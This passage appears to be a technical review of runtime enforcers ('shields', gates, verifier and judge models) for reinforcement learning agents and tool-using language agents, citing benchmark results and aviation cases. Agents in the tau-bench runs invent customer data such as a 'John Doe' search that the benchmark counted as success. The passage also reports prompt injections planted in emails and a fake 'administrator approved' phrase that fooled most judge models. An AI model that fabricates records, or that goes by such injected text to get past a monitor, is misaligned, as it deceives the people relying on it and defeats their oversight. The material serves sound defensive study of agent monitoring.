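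These objections are a reason for caution about the speed-ups above. The drone curves average five runs, but Alshiekh and colleagues do not say how many runs they used for theirs. In their car experiment, at least, a crash restarts the run, so the unshielded car did not have to learn to keep driving after a crash.

A shield also contains knowledge about the environment that an unshielded agent has to discover by trial and error, and no choice of seeds can remove this difference. The speed-up might therefore come from the information rather than the blocking. Carr and colleagues tested this on the maze of traps by giving an unshielded agent its usual observations, a list of the positions it might be in, and the list of actions a shield would permit. A shielded agent with only the usual observations still did far better, so telling the agent which actions were safe was not enough, at least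 in this maze.

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, build the shield's model from the agent's own runs, so nobody has to supply it in advance. Their first shield permits everything because nothing is known yet, which leaves the agent unprotected at the start of training, when it acts most randomly. After each batch of runs, a program learns a new model of the safety-relevant events and computes a new shield from it. On slippery grids, the later shields prevented many violations.

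### Removing the enforcer gradually

A designer may want to train with a shield and then remove it, for example because the shield is stricter than necessary or because the agent is easier to verify alone. Carr and colleagues compared two ways of removing the shield, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In both, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes. It was then either switched off at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

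| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly removed, violations occurred in about 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. The agents that lost their shield had learned where the rewards were, and they kept earning more than those that never had one. But they had never tried the forbidden actions, so they had no experience from which to learn what to avoid.

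With gradual removal, the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and experiences the consequences, while the shield still prevents most accidents. The violation count during learning is low partly because the shield is still on some of the time. The drop from 502 violations to 5 after learning is stronger evidence that the agents had learned to avoid violations.

Gradually removing the shield works only if the reward discourages what the shield forbids. In these tasks, a violation loses the agent up to 1,000 points or ends the run before it can collect its reward. The courier's reward does not discourage crashes enough, so the courier would switch to the short route as its shield was gradually removed. Gradual removal also gives up the shield's guarantee, and Carr and colleagues suggest it for cases where a violation would be unfortunate but not critical.

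### Enforcement against constrained training

The docking study compared enforcers with penalties, and the CRAX tests described earlier compared penalties with adjustable multipliers. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared an enforcer with a multiplier. Its agents balance a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a small quadrotor. At each decision, the agent chooses a control signal and how long to hold it before measuring again. Long intervals reduce communication and computation, but the machine may tip over before the next measurement. The score is the average interval, in seconds.

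The enforcer predicts the tilt at the next measurement. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the enforcer switches to a backup controller and the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points. A second group of agents trained with neither the enforcer nor this penalty. A third group trained with a multiplier that increased the penalty for failing the same prediction test, but nothing blocked these agents' actions. All groups used DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and each had three training runs. The table shows the best model saved during training.

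| Task | Enforcer and penalty | Neither | Multiplier | Steps above the tilt threshold with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 8.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 35.4% |

Agents with the enforcer had the longest intervals between measurements on all three tasks. Haroon and colleagues argue that the enforcer lets an agent choose long intervals, while an agent with only a multiplier has to measure more often to guard against violations. On the cart, the multiplier prevented violations but halved the interval.

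The enforcer's advantage is less clear for the final models. The quadrotor's interval was 0.151 seconds with the enforcer and 0.132 with the multiplier, and the cart's was 0.150 and 0.121. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. On the pendulum, the enforcer's advantage was still clear, at 0.343 seconds against 0.193.

The study also removed the enforcer and its penalty together, so it cannot show which of them helped. Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty alone was enough for docking, and a penalty-only group would have tested whether the same is true here. Haroon and colleagues list zero violations for the enforced agents "by construction", but in their appendix they prove only that the backup controller does not increase a combined measure of the machine's deviation in a simplified linear model. They acknowledge that the tilt itself can still grow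 for a while.

The differences almost disappeared with another algorithm, SAC. On a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, SAC reached an interval of 0.302 seconds with the enforcer, about 0.310 without it and about 0.311 with a multiplier. The agents with a multiplier had no violations, while those trained with neither the enforcer nor its penalty tilted about twice as far. In normal test runs, the enforcer never overrode the SAC agents that had trained with it.

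The two studies differ on which algorithms work well with an enforcer. In the docking tasks, PPO benefited and SAC failed. Haroon and colleagues found the opposite on the pendulum, where PPO either measured as often as possible or kept triggering overrides, and never got beyond about 0.09 seconds. They suggest that algorithms that store and reuse past experience learn more from rare, heavy penalties. The docking penalties were small and frequent, and the designers had set them with PPO in mind. The best algorithm therefore seems to depend at least as much on the reward as on the enforcer.

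## Runtime enforcement of tool-using language agents: safety gained and tasks lost

In one experiment, a language agent completed over a quarter fewer tasks with an enforcer than without one. In another, adding an enforcer almost doubled the number of tasks an agent completed within the rules. The two enforcers differed in how they evaluated tool calls and how they helped the agent continue after a block.

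### Exact rules and fallible judges

Before a tool call runs, an enforcer can check the tool's name, the arguments, the record of earlier calls and sometimes the database behind the tool.

The email and payments assistant that Ray describes must stay within its daily transfer cap, send nothing after the user revokes its access, and never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the first two rules exactly. The third depends on what an email's text means, so designers usually have another model check it.

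Exact rules can also cover several calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, formalise a log-in rule for a shop's customer-service agent. The agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully identified the user and the order belongs to that user. The enforcer checks ownership in the order database, because the earlier calls may not show it.

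A judge model typically returns a score, and the enforcer blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. Ray's judges rate how likely an action is to break a rule, from 0 to 100. A judge built for one kind of harm may miss another. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in a small hand-written test set, but only 54% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo. This benchmark tests agents against text planted in emails or web pages to hijack them.

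### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Suppose a judge gives each outgoing email one of four scores, and a labelled sample shows how often each score occurs:

| Score | Share of forbidden emails | Share of permitted emails | Permitted share ÷ forbidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 2% | 0.03 |
| High | 25% | 8% | 0.32 |
| Medium | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Low | 5% | 70% | 14 |

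Let f(s) and p(s) be the shares of forbidden and permitted emails with score s, and let b(s) be the probability that the enforcer blocks that score. The miss rate and the false-block rate are then

misses = 1 − Σ f(s) · b(s)
false blocks = Σ p(s) · b(s)

The last column of the table shows the trade-off between catching forbidden emails and blocking permitted ones. Blocking "very high" scores catches many forbidden emails and few permitted ones, while blocking "low" scores does the opposite. The best rule therefore blocks the highest scores first and works down until it misses few enough forbidden emails. If a rule blocked some low scores while allowing some high ones, the designer could swap them, catch just as many forbidden emails and block fewer permitted ones. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

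| Scores blocked | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Very high | 40% | 2% |
| High and above | 15% | 10% |
| Medium and above | 5% | 30% |
| All | 0% | 100% |

Randomly blocking some of the actions with medium scores gives error rates between those of blocking all of them and blocking none. For example, blocking them half the time results in 10% misses and 20% false blocks. No rule that uses only these scores can do better, so improving on this requires a better judge or more information.

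The trade-off is harsher in practice because violations are usually rare and misses add up over a long task. If 100 of 10,000 emails are forbidden, blocking "high and above" stops 85 of them along with 990 permitted emails, so more than nine in ten blocks are false. If an agent makes ten forbidden proposals and the judge's errors are independent, a 15% miss rate lets at least one through 80% of the time. Getting this below 5% requires a miss rate of about 0.5% per proposal, which here means blocking 93% of permitted emails.

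Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate and 35 malicious instructions from AgentDojo, choosing each judge's threshold from labelled malicious examples. When the target was to miss at most 5% of malicious instructions, every judge blocked every instruction, because half the sample contained too few malicious instructions to establish so low a rate. When the target was 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of malicious instructions and blocked 78% of legitimate ones. Ray gave the judges each instruction without its context, so the figures may not hold for a working agent.

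Attackers can also address the judge directly. A short phrase claiming that an administrator had approved the action raised the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The phrase cannot affect a spending cap, because the cap checks only the recipient, the amount and the date.

### When a block changes the next proposal

The calculation above assumes that blocking one proposal has no effect on the next. Ray proves that without this assumption, recordings of an agent running without an enforcer may not be enough to determine how much enforcement will reduce its performance.

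The proof compares two agents that each make two proposals. Each agent's first proposal is forbidden half the time, and the judge's score carries no information. If the enforcer allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless, so both agents look identical in recordings made without an enforcer. If the enforcer blocks the first proposal, agent A's second is still harmless, but agent B's is forbidden half the time. An enforcer that must never miss a forbidden proposal therefore has to block the first proposal of both agents and the second proposal of agent B. On average, it blocks 0.5 permitted proposals per task with A and 1.0 with B.

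A second model shows how retries can undermine a threshold. Of the agent's first proposals, 40% get a high score, and 80% of these are forbidden. The rest get a low score, and 20% of these are forbidden. An allowed proposal ends the task, and a blocked one leads to a retry, which always gets a low score. Without an enforcer, 44% of tasks end in a violation. With an enforcer that blocks high scores, first proposals cause violations in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of tasks. Retries after a blocked high-scoring proposal are forbidden 60% of the time, and the enforcer allows them because their scores are low. They add 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, for a total of 36%.

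An enforcer that keeps a record of what it has blocked can apply a stricter test to retries. When violations are held at 5%, the best enforcer of this kind blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per task, compared with 1.14 for the best enforcer with a fixed threshold.

### Two judges in a running agent

Measuring these effects requires running the agent with the enforcer on. Ray tested a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, with no enforcer and with each of two enforcers, for 949 AgentDojo episodes per condition. The lighter enforcer used a 7-billion-parameter judge and blocked anything it scored 70 or more. The stricter one used a 3-billion-parameter judge and blocked anything it scored 50 or more. Each table cell gives the results with no enforcer, the lighter one and the stricter one, in that order.

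| Type of task | Episodes | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 38.2% / 39.6% / 37.5% | 0% / 32% / 91% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 105 | 25 / 11 / 3 | 21.9% / 12.4% / 16.2% | 0% / 35% / 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 / 9 / 1 | 10.7% / 9.3% / 6.4% | 0% / 0% / 62% |
| Workspace (office tasks) | 560 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26.4% / 26.4% / 16.3% | 0% / 3% / 85% |
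| All | 949 | 45 / 30 / 4 | 25.4% / 24.3% / 18.0% | 0% / 12% / 78% |

The stricter enforcer stopped most attacks, but task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. About 57 of the roughly 70 lost tasks were workspace tasks, where no attack succeeded even without an enforcer. In banking, the enforcer blocked 91% of the agent's calls, but the agent completed almost as many tasks as before, so the share of blocked calls is a poor predictor of the number of tasks lost.

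The lighter enforcer had little effect overall. It reduced attacks by a statistically significant amount only for Slack, where task success also fell from 21.9% to 12.4%.

The stricter enforcer probably succeeded because it blocked almost everything, not because it recognised attacks. In a separate test, Ray showed the judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The 3-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 15 pairs and the same score in the other 108. The 7-billion-parameter judge got 116 pairs right.

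A good score on fixed examples did not guarantee a useful enforcer. Gemma-2-9B was the reference judge in the fixed test, but it did not significantly reduce successful attacks on the running agent at any of three thresholds. At one setting it blocked 35% of banking calls, and task success fell from 41% to 33% while successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9.

Ray also repeated 389 episodes with and without the stricter enforcer. An attack succeeded only without the enforcer in 34 episodes and only with it in 5. Ray takes the 5 as proof that a block can divert the agent into a different attack. Some of them may be due to chance, since successful attacks in the travel episodes rose from 8 to 9 under the lighter enforcer even though it blocked no travel calls.

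### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how many tasks agents complete without breaking a rule. They ran 2,970 simulated conversations on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. A second model plays the customer, the agent has a written rulebook, and a task succeeds if the final database matches the correct one.

One agent acted directly. Two others planned each action and submitted it to a verifier, and only one of the two verifiers had the rulebook. The same model planned, acted and verified. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent received a critique and could revise its proposal. The next table compares the direct agent with the agent whose verifier had the rulebook.

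| Model and domain | All successes | Successes without a violation | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The highest rate of compliant success was only 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with a verifier that lacked the rulebook. But compliant success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one barely changed the total number of successes. The "tax" was therefore mostly extra computation, which brought little benefit.

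Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden retail proposals. Their audit nevertheless found invented data, such as made-up customer names, in 93.7% of that model's retail runs, including runs without a verifier. The two figures can hardly refer to the same violations. Even if every run without a verifier contained invented data, about 90% of the runs with a verifier did too. Each run would need around 40 forbidden proposals for a verifier that intercepts 94% of them to miss at least one that often, but runs had at most 15 turns.

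More likely, the verifier failed to detect what the audit counted. In one run, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark recorded a success. Sah and colleagues observe that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty establishing where an identifier came from. They propose a program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call.

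The enforcer could not guarantee compliance, because after three rejections in one turn it accepted the agent's last proposal. This rule had little influence on the results. It applied in only 28 runs, and only one of those ended in success.

The study attributes the low compliance to agents that cannot recover from a block. Its figures only partly support this. With a verifier, agents succeeded in 21.3% of runs that had neither a rejection nor a tool error, and in 18.7% of runs that had only rejections. The rate fell to 7.7% when both occurred, but those runs may have been harder. All these rates include successes that broke a rule.

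Both models are small, and larger ones may recover better. Dantas and colleagues point out that the verifier-tax finding rests on this single study and needs independent replication.

### Blocking the write that would spoil the task

Exact rules produced a very different result on similar airline tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) examined the newer τ²-bench, where a tool will cancel a non-refundable booking if the request is well formed. Of the failures they observed, 78% were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

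Four small programs, called gates, read each proposed tool call and the database before any change is made. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, one checks baggage charges, one prevents changes to the number of passengers, and one requires the agent to read a record before changing it. If a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs per condition. A repeat with 750 new runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

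The gain came mainly from tasks where a gate intervened. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran this experiment only once.

Blocking can raise success here because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden cancellation fails the task. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 attempts because the gate relied on the booking record instead of the customer's story. Agents without the gates solved it at most once in 16 attempts.

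Exact checks can still encode a rule badly. Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 | 0 |

They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. However, removing it from a set of five gates lowered success by only 2 percentage points, while removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. The overall gain is therefore better established than the contribution of each gate.

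The gates did not help where tools already refused forbidden requests. On eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% without the gates to 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, though a coding error in one gate also blocked valid retries. If a gate crashes, it lets the call through, so the guarantee holds only while the gate's code works.

### Correcting a call while the model writes it

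Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, can intervene before the agent has finished writing a call. It translates the rules and the record so far into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether the proposed call fits them. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard just the offending part, such as a tool name or an argument, and make the model choose again. With closed models, whose providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, Agent-C rejects the whole call and asks for another.

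Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench against DynaGuard, which uses a judge model, and AgentSpec, which checks exact rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. The researchers did not run DynaGuard or AgentSpec with closed models.

| Model and domain | No enforcer | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.3 | 7.2 | 29.4 | 42.1 |
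| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5 | 9.6 | 37.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 12.0 | 16.8 | 26.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3 | 17.0 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5 | – | – | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0 | – | – | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0 | – | – | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0 | – | – | 42.8 |

Agents with Agent-C obeyed the formal rules in every run. Without an enforcer, Qwen3-32B obeyed them in only 37.7% of retail tasks, so its score there could not exceed 37.7% however many tasks it finished. Part of the Qwen models' large gain may therefore come from making finished tasks compliant rather than from finishing more of them. Stronger models broke fewer rules in ordinary conversations and gained less, but they still had serious lapses when customers tried to exploit them. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29%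 of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with an enforcer and 333 seconds without one. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the rate of compliant success was 42.1% with partial correction and 36.5% when the model was asked again. Partial correction also reduced the tokens wasted on rejected calls from 257 to 18 per turn.

### A verified plan to return to

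An agent may comply with a rejection but be unable to work out what to do next. Soteria, which He and colleagues built around their monitor, gives the agent a plan that a program has already checked.

If a customer wants to cancel a reservation, the model first writes a plan with branches, such as "look up the booking, cancel if it is less than 24 hours old, otherwise refuse". A program verifier then checks that every path obeys the rules, supplies valid inputs to the tools and cannot get stuck. It rejects this plan because no step checks whether the passenger has already flown, and the model has up to eight attempts to repair it. With reusable sub-plans for standard procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

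During the task, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results come in. The agent may depart from the plan, but the monitor checks every tool call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees the reason and the remaining steps. If the plan has no suitable alternative, the agent has to work one out itself.

The plan also helps with rules that require a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that decides one call at a time cannot enforce every such rule, as an earlier section showed, but the verifier can at least confirm in advance that every successful path includes the required step.

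He and colleagues tested four models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and on 43 Toolathlon tasks, which involve long sequences of work with files and documents. They compared Soteria with AgentSpec, a second rule monitor and NeMo Guardrails, which asks a model to judge each call. The table shows results for two of the models, as percentages of tasks.

| Model and tasks | No enforcer, all completed | No enforcer, within the rules | Best other enforcer, within the rules | Soteria, within the rules |
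|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Toolathlon | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules, as expected of a working monitor tested on the rules it enforces. The rise in completed tasks is more informative. Opus completed 53.5% of retail tasks without an enforcer and 90.4% with one, a gain that preventing violations alone could not have produced. Its main problem was failing to act. In one task, it found the right customer, order and product in eleven calls, then passed the case to a human instead of making the exchange. With a plan that named the next step, it completed the exchange.

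Opus still completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria (18.6%) than without an enforcer (30.2%), although more of the completed tasks were within the rules. Planning also made customer-service tasks more expensive: an airline task with GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.125 instead of $0.031, because the model wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks needed only one plan and usually became cheaper.

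Soteria's advantage over a simple rule monitor is less certain than it looks in the table, because each result there comes from one attempt per task. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. NeMo averaged 37.6%, and the agent without an enforcer averaged 35.2%.

### Why some agents recover

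The kind of rule matters partly because exact checks avoid the judge's trade-off. In He and colleagues' customer-service tests, AgentSpec led to more compliant successes than NeMo in seven of eight comparisons, though often by only a few points. Exact checks can also reduce how often a judge is needed. For Ray's rule about personal data, a program can allow every email addressed to an approved recipient without calling the judge. If 90% of permitted emails go to such recipients, a judge that wrongly blocks 10% of the permitted emails it checks will stop only 1% of all permitted emails.

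An exact rule helps less if the tool already enforces it. In He and colleagues' retail tests, AgentSpec slightly lowered compliant success for three models and lowered it from 46.5% to 37.7% for Opus. Reddy and colleagues also found no benefit in retail. Kamath and colleagues saw large retail gains from AgentSpec, but their Qwen models broke the rules far more often to begin with.

The enforcers also gave agents different amounts of help after a block. Ray's only dropped the call, Reddy and colleagues' gave a reason, Agent-C forced another choice, and Soteria showed the remaining steps. An explanation alone is evidently not enough, since the verifier in *The Verifier Tax* also explained its rejections. It can fall short even when the rules are exact. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent was repeatedly blocked by the same gate and failed all five attempts.

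Model size alone cannot explain poor recovery. Qwen3-8B reached 42.1% compliant success on retail tasks with Agent-C, while the slightly larger GLM-4-9B reached at most 4.4% with a verifier. The two studies also counted violations differently, and the audit by Sah and colleagues was especially strict about invented data.

No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the reason they gave the agent after a block may have caused part of their gain, and that they did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. A direct test would keep the agent, tasks and exact rules the same, and change only whether a blocked agent receives a bare refusal, a reason or a verified next step.

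## When the specification, model or sensor is wrong

A shield keeps an agent safe only if the specification and environment model are complete and the sensors measure the state correctly. Training also depends on correct inputs, but a mistake that stops a shielded agent from moving can cause an agent trained with penalties to take excessive risks.

### The courier with faulty rules and maps

Three versions of the courier learn on the real streets, and each can refuse a trip and earn nothing. One works behind an absolute shield, one receives a reward of −75 for each crash, and one has trained under a limit of 2% crashes.

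| Error | Absolute shield | Penalty of 75 | Crash limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Long route | Long route | Short route on 40% of trips, long on 60% |
| No rule against crossing a playground | Playground | Playground | Short route on 40%, playground on 60% |
| Needless rule against residential streets | Refuses every trip | Short route, 5% crashes | Short route on 40%, refuses 60% |
| Map omits the crash risk on the short route | Short route, 5% crashes | Long route | Same as without the error |
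| Map adds a 5% crash risk to the long route | Refuses every trip | Long route | Same as without the error |

The playground is a new shortcut that earns 8 and never ends in a crash. Nobody has written a rule against it, so all three couriers use it. A courier with no safety measures would take the short route instead, because it earns 9.5 on average. The measures against crashes made the playground attractive, so a designer who adds a rule also has to check what the agent will do instead.

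The needless rule forbids residential streets, which the long route uses. The shield therefore blocks both routes, and the company notices within a day because no parcels arrive. If the designer of the penalised courier turns the same rule into a fine of 1 per trip, the long route earns 5 while the short route still earns 5.75, so the courier switches to the short route and starts crashing on 5% of its trips. Any fine above 0.25 has this effect. The constrained courier has a separate limit of zero on residential streets. It stays within both limits, but it refuses most of its trips and its average reward falls from 7.4 to 3.8.

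Map errors affect the shield directly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield cannot protect against a dangerous state that the model wrongly lists as harmless. The trained couriers avoid these errors by learning from real crashes, which the shield is supposed to prevent, but they lose this advantage if they train in a simulator built from the same map. If the map wrongly shows a risk on the long route, for example, the penalised courier expects 1.95 from that route and 5.75 from the short one, so it again chooses the short route, which is the dangerous one.

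Overestimating a danger can also weaken a shield with a relative threshold, which compares each action with the safest alternative. If the map gives both routes a 5% risk, the short route appears as safe as the other, so the shield allows it.

### Faulty sensors and classifiers

Suppose the short route is dangerous only when it is icy. Ice forms on 10% of days, and half the short-route trips on those days end in a crash, so the route's average crash rate is still 5%. The courier has a camera, and the shield blocks the short route whenever the camera reports ice. If the camera works, the courier never crashes and earns 9.6 per trip.

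If the camera always reports clear roads, the shield never intervenes and the crash rate returns to 5%. If the camera always reports ice, the courier takes the long route every day and earns 6. The shield follows its rule in both cases. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly.

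A trained policy's behaviour depends on when the camera fails. If the camera reported clear roads throughout training, the penalised courier learned that "clear" comes with a 5% crash rate, so it takes the long route. If the camera broke only after training, the courier has learned to rely on it and crashes as often as the shielded one. Learning can therefore compensate for a sensor that was already unreliable during training, but not for a new fault, unless the policy has other evidence or continues to learn.

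Training needs its own sensor to detect the harm. If that sensor misses half of all crashes, the short route appears to earn about 7.6 under the penalty, so the courier always takes it. The constrained courier takes it on 80% of trips and actually crashes on 4% of all trips. A shield doesn't need a crash detector, because its map already shows where crashes can happen.

### Exact errors and blurred ones

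An enforcer applies a mistaken rule every time, because it computes the same answer from the same inputs. Every courier in a fleet with the same shield will cross the playground. A neural network has learned only an approximation of what its rewards favoured, so it may sometimes depart from a rule, whether the rule is bad or good.

If a written rule gives the wrong answer in 10 of 1,000 situations, an enforcer makes exactly those 10 mistakes. A policy that ignores the rule at random 3% of the time makes about 39, because most of its departures occur where the rule is right. A policy that departs from the rule in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and only 0.5% of the cases where it is right makes about 9. Departing from the rule therefore reduces mistakes only if most of the departures occur where the rule is wrong.

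The count also assumes that situations arise independently of the agent, but the agent partly chooses them. A policy that maximises reward will return on every trip to a gap that increases its reward, and an attacker who finds a gap can use it repeatedly. An exact error is therefore worst when it is a miss that the policy or an attacker can exploit. It is also bad when it is a false block that does serious harm and that nobody can lift quickly. A blurred version is worse when the rule is correct and a single violation would be a disaster. It is also harder to investigate, because the failure may not recur when an engineer repeats the test.

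### Finding and fixing a mistake

To keep the courier off the playground, the designer of a shield adds one forbidden cell and recomputes the shield. If the rule is enforced by a penalty instead, the designer has to add a new term, retrain the network and test whether its behaviour changed, because the old rule isn't stored in one place where it could be edited. Retraining may also change other behaviour.

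People can find errors in a formal rule by comparing it with the written policy, but nobody could find the same errors by reading a network's weights. To show how Agent-C, their enforcer for tool calls, works, Kamath and colleagues present two rules that differ from the shop's written policy, though the rules may be simplified for illustration. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode. The formal rule accepts only a look-up by email, so it would block an agent that had correctly identified someone by name and postcode. The policy also allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formal rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's card would pass, unless the refund tool has its own check. Each rule needs only a small correction.

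*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) defends the use of formal rules to contain advanced AI. One of its central arguments is that people with different interests can audit an explicit specification, whereas it is unclear how a written list of principles used in training translates into behaviour. This advantage is limited, because an auditor can spot a wrong rule much more easily than a missing one.

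### Two automatic systems in aircraft

Aviation has long used software that overrides pilots. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with Auto GCAS, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system it had developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

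NASA lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid collisions. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work. Otherwise, pilots who fly low on purpose would face constant false blocks and might switch the system off.

Auto GCAS closely resembles the simplex filter described earlier, with the pilot as the policy and the pull-up as the backup controller. But the pilot can override it, so not every action has to pass through the enforcer. Its priorities also allow some missed threats to reduce needless interventions. Like any shield, it relies on its model, so it can't protect the aircraft from a hill missing from the map.

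Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The original version relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor was miscalibrated and read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019). MCAS lowered the nose repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it, and all 189 people on board died. Another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 157 people died.

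MCAS is a weaker analogy because it added its own command whenever a reading crossed a threshold, rather than deciding whether to allow a proposed action. It did not check whether that command would fly the aircraft into the ground. A shield would at least test the replacement action against its model, but with a false sensor reading it would test that action for the wrong aircraft state.

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review, the new software compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot push harder than the pilot can counteract with the control column. These changes limit the damage from a wrong input, which is useful for any enforcer whose sensors can fail.

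### Learning the model from experience

If a hand-drawn map may be wrong, the obvious alternative is to build it from data. The method of Tappler and colleagues, whose early shields permit everything, works in several steps:

1. A function supplied by the designer reduces each recorded state to its safety-relevant features.
2. The program arranges the recorded runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch.
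3. It merges two points in the tree if statistical tests find no difference in what happened after them. This turns a collection of separate runs into a general model.
4. It converts the counts on each branch into probabilities and computes a shield from them.

The designer still has to write the specification and choose the features. If the features leave out ice, no amount of data will reveal that ice matters. Tappler and colleagues also describe an earlier method that starts with a known map and re-estimates only its probabilities. That method could correct a wrong crash rate but not add a missing road.

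Rare dangers are the main difficulty. There is an 8% chance that the courier makes 50 trips by the short route without a crash, and a model built from those trips would show no risk. As a rule of thumb, n trips without a crash show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crash-free trips. Overestimates of risk can last even longer. If the first trips on a safe road happen to go badly, the shield may block that road, and then no new trips can correct the estimate.

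An enforcer can also check for signs that its model is wrong. Soteria, built by He and colleagues, compares each tool's result with what the tool's formal description specifies. If they conflict, it aborts the run, because any plan verified with that description is no longer reliable. Ammann proposes a similar monitor for physical systems, which would switch to a cautious backup when observations contradict the model.

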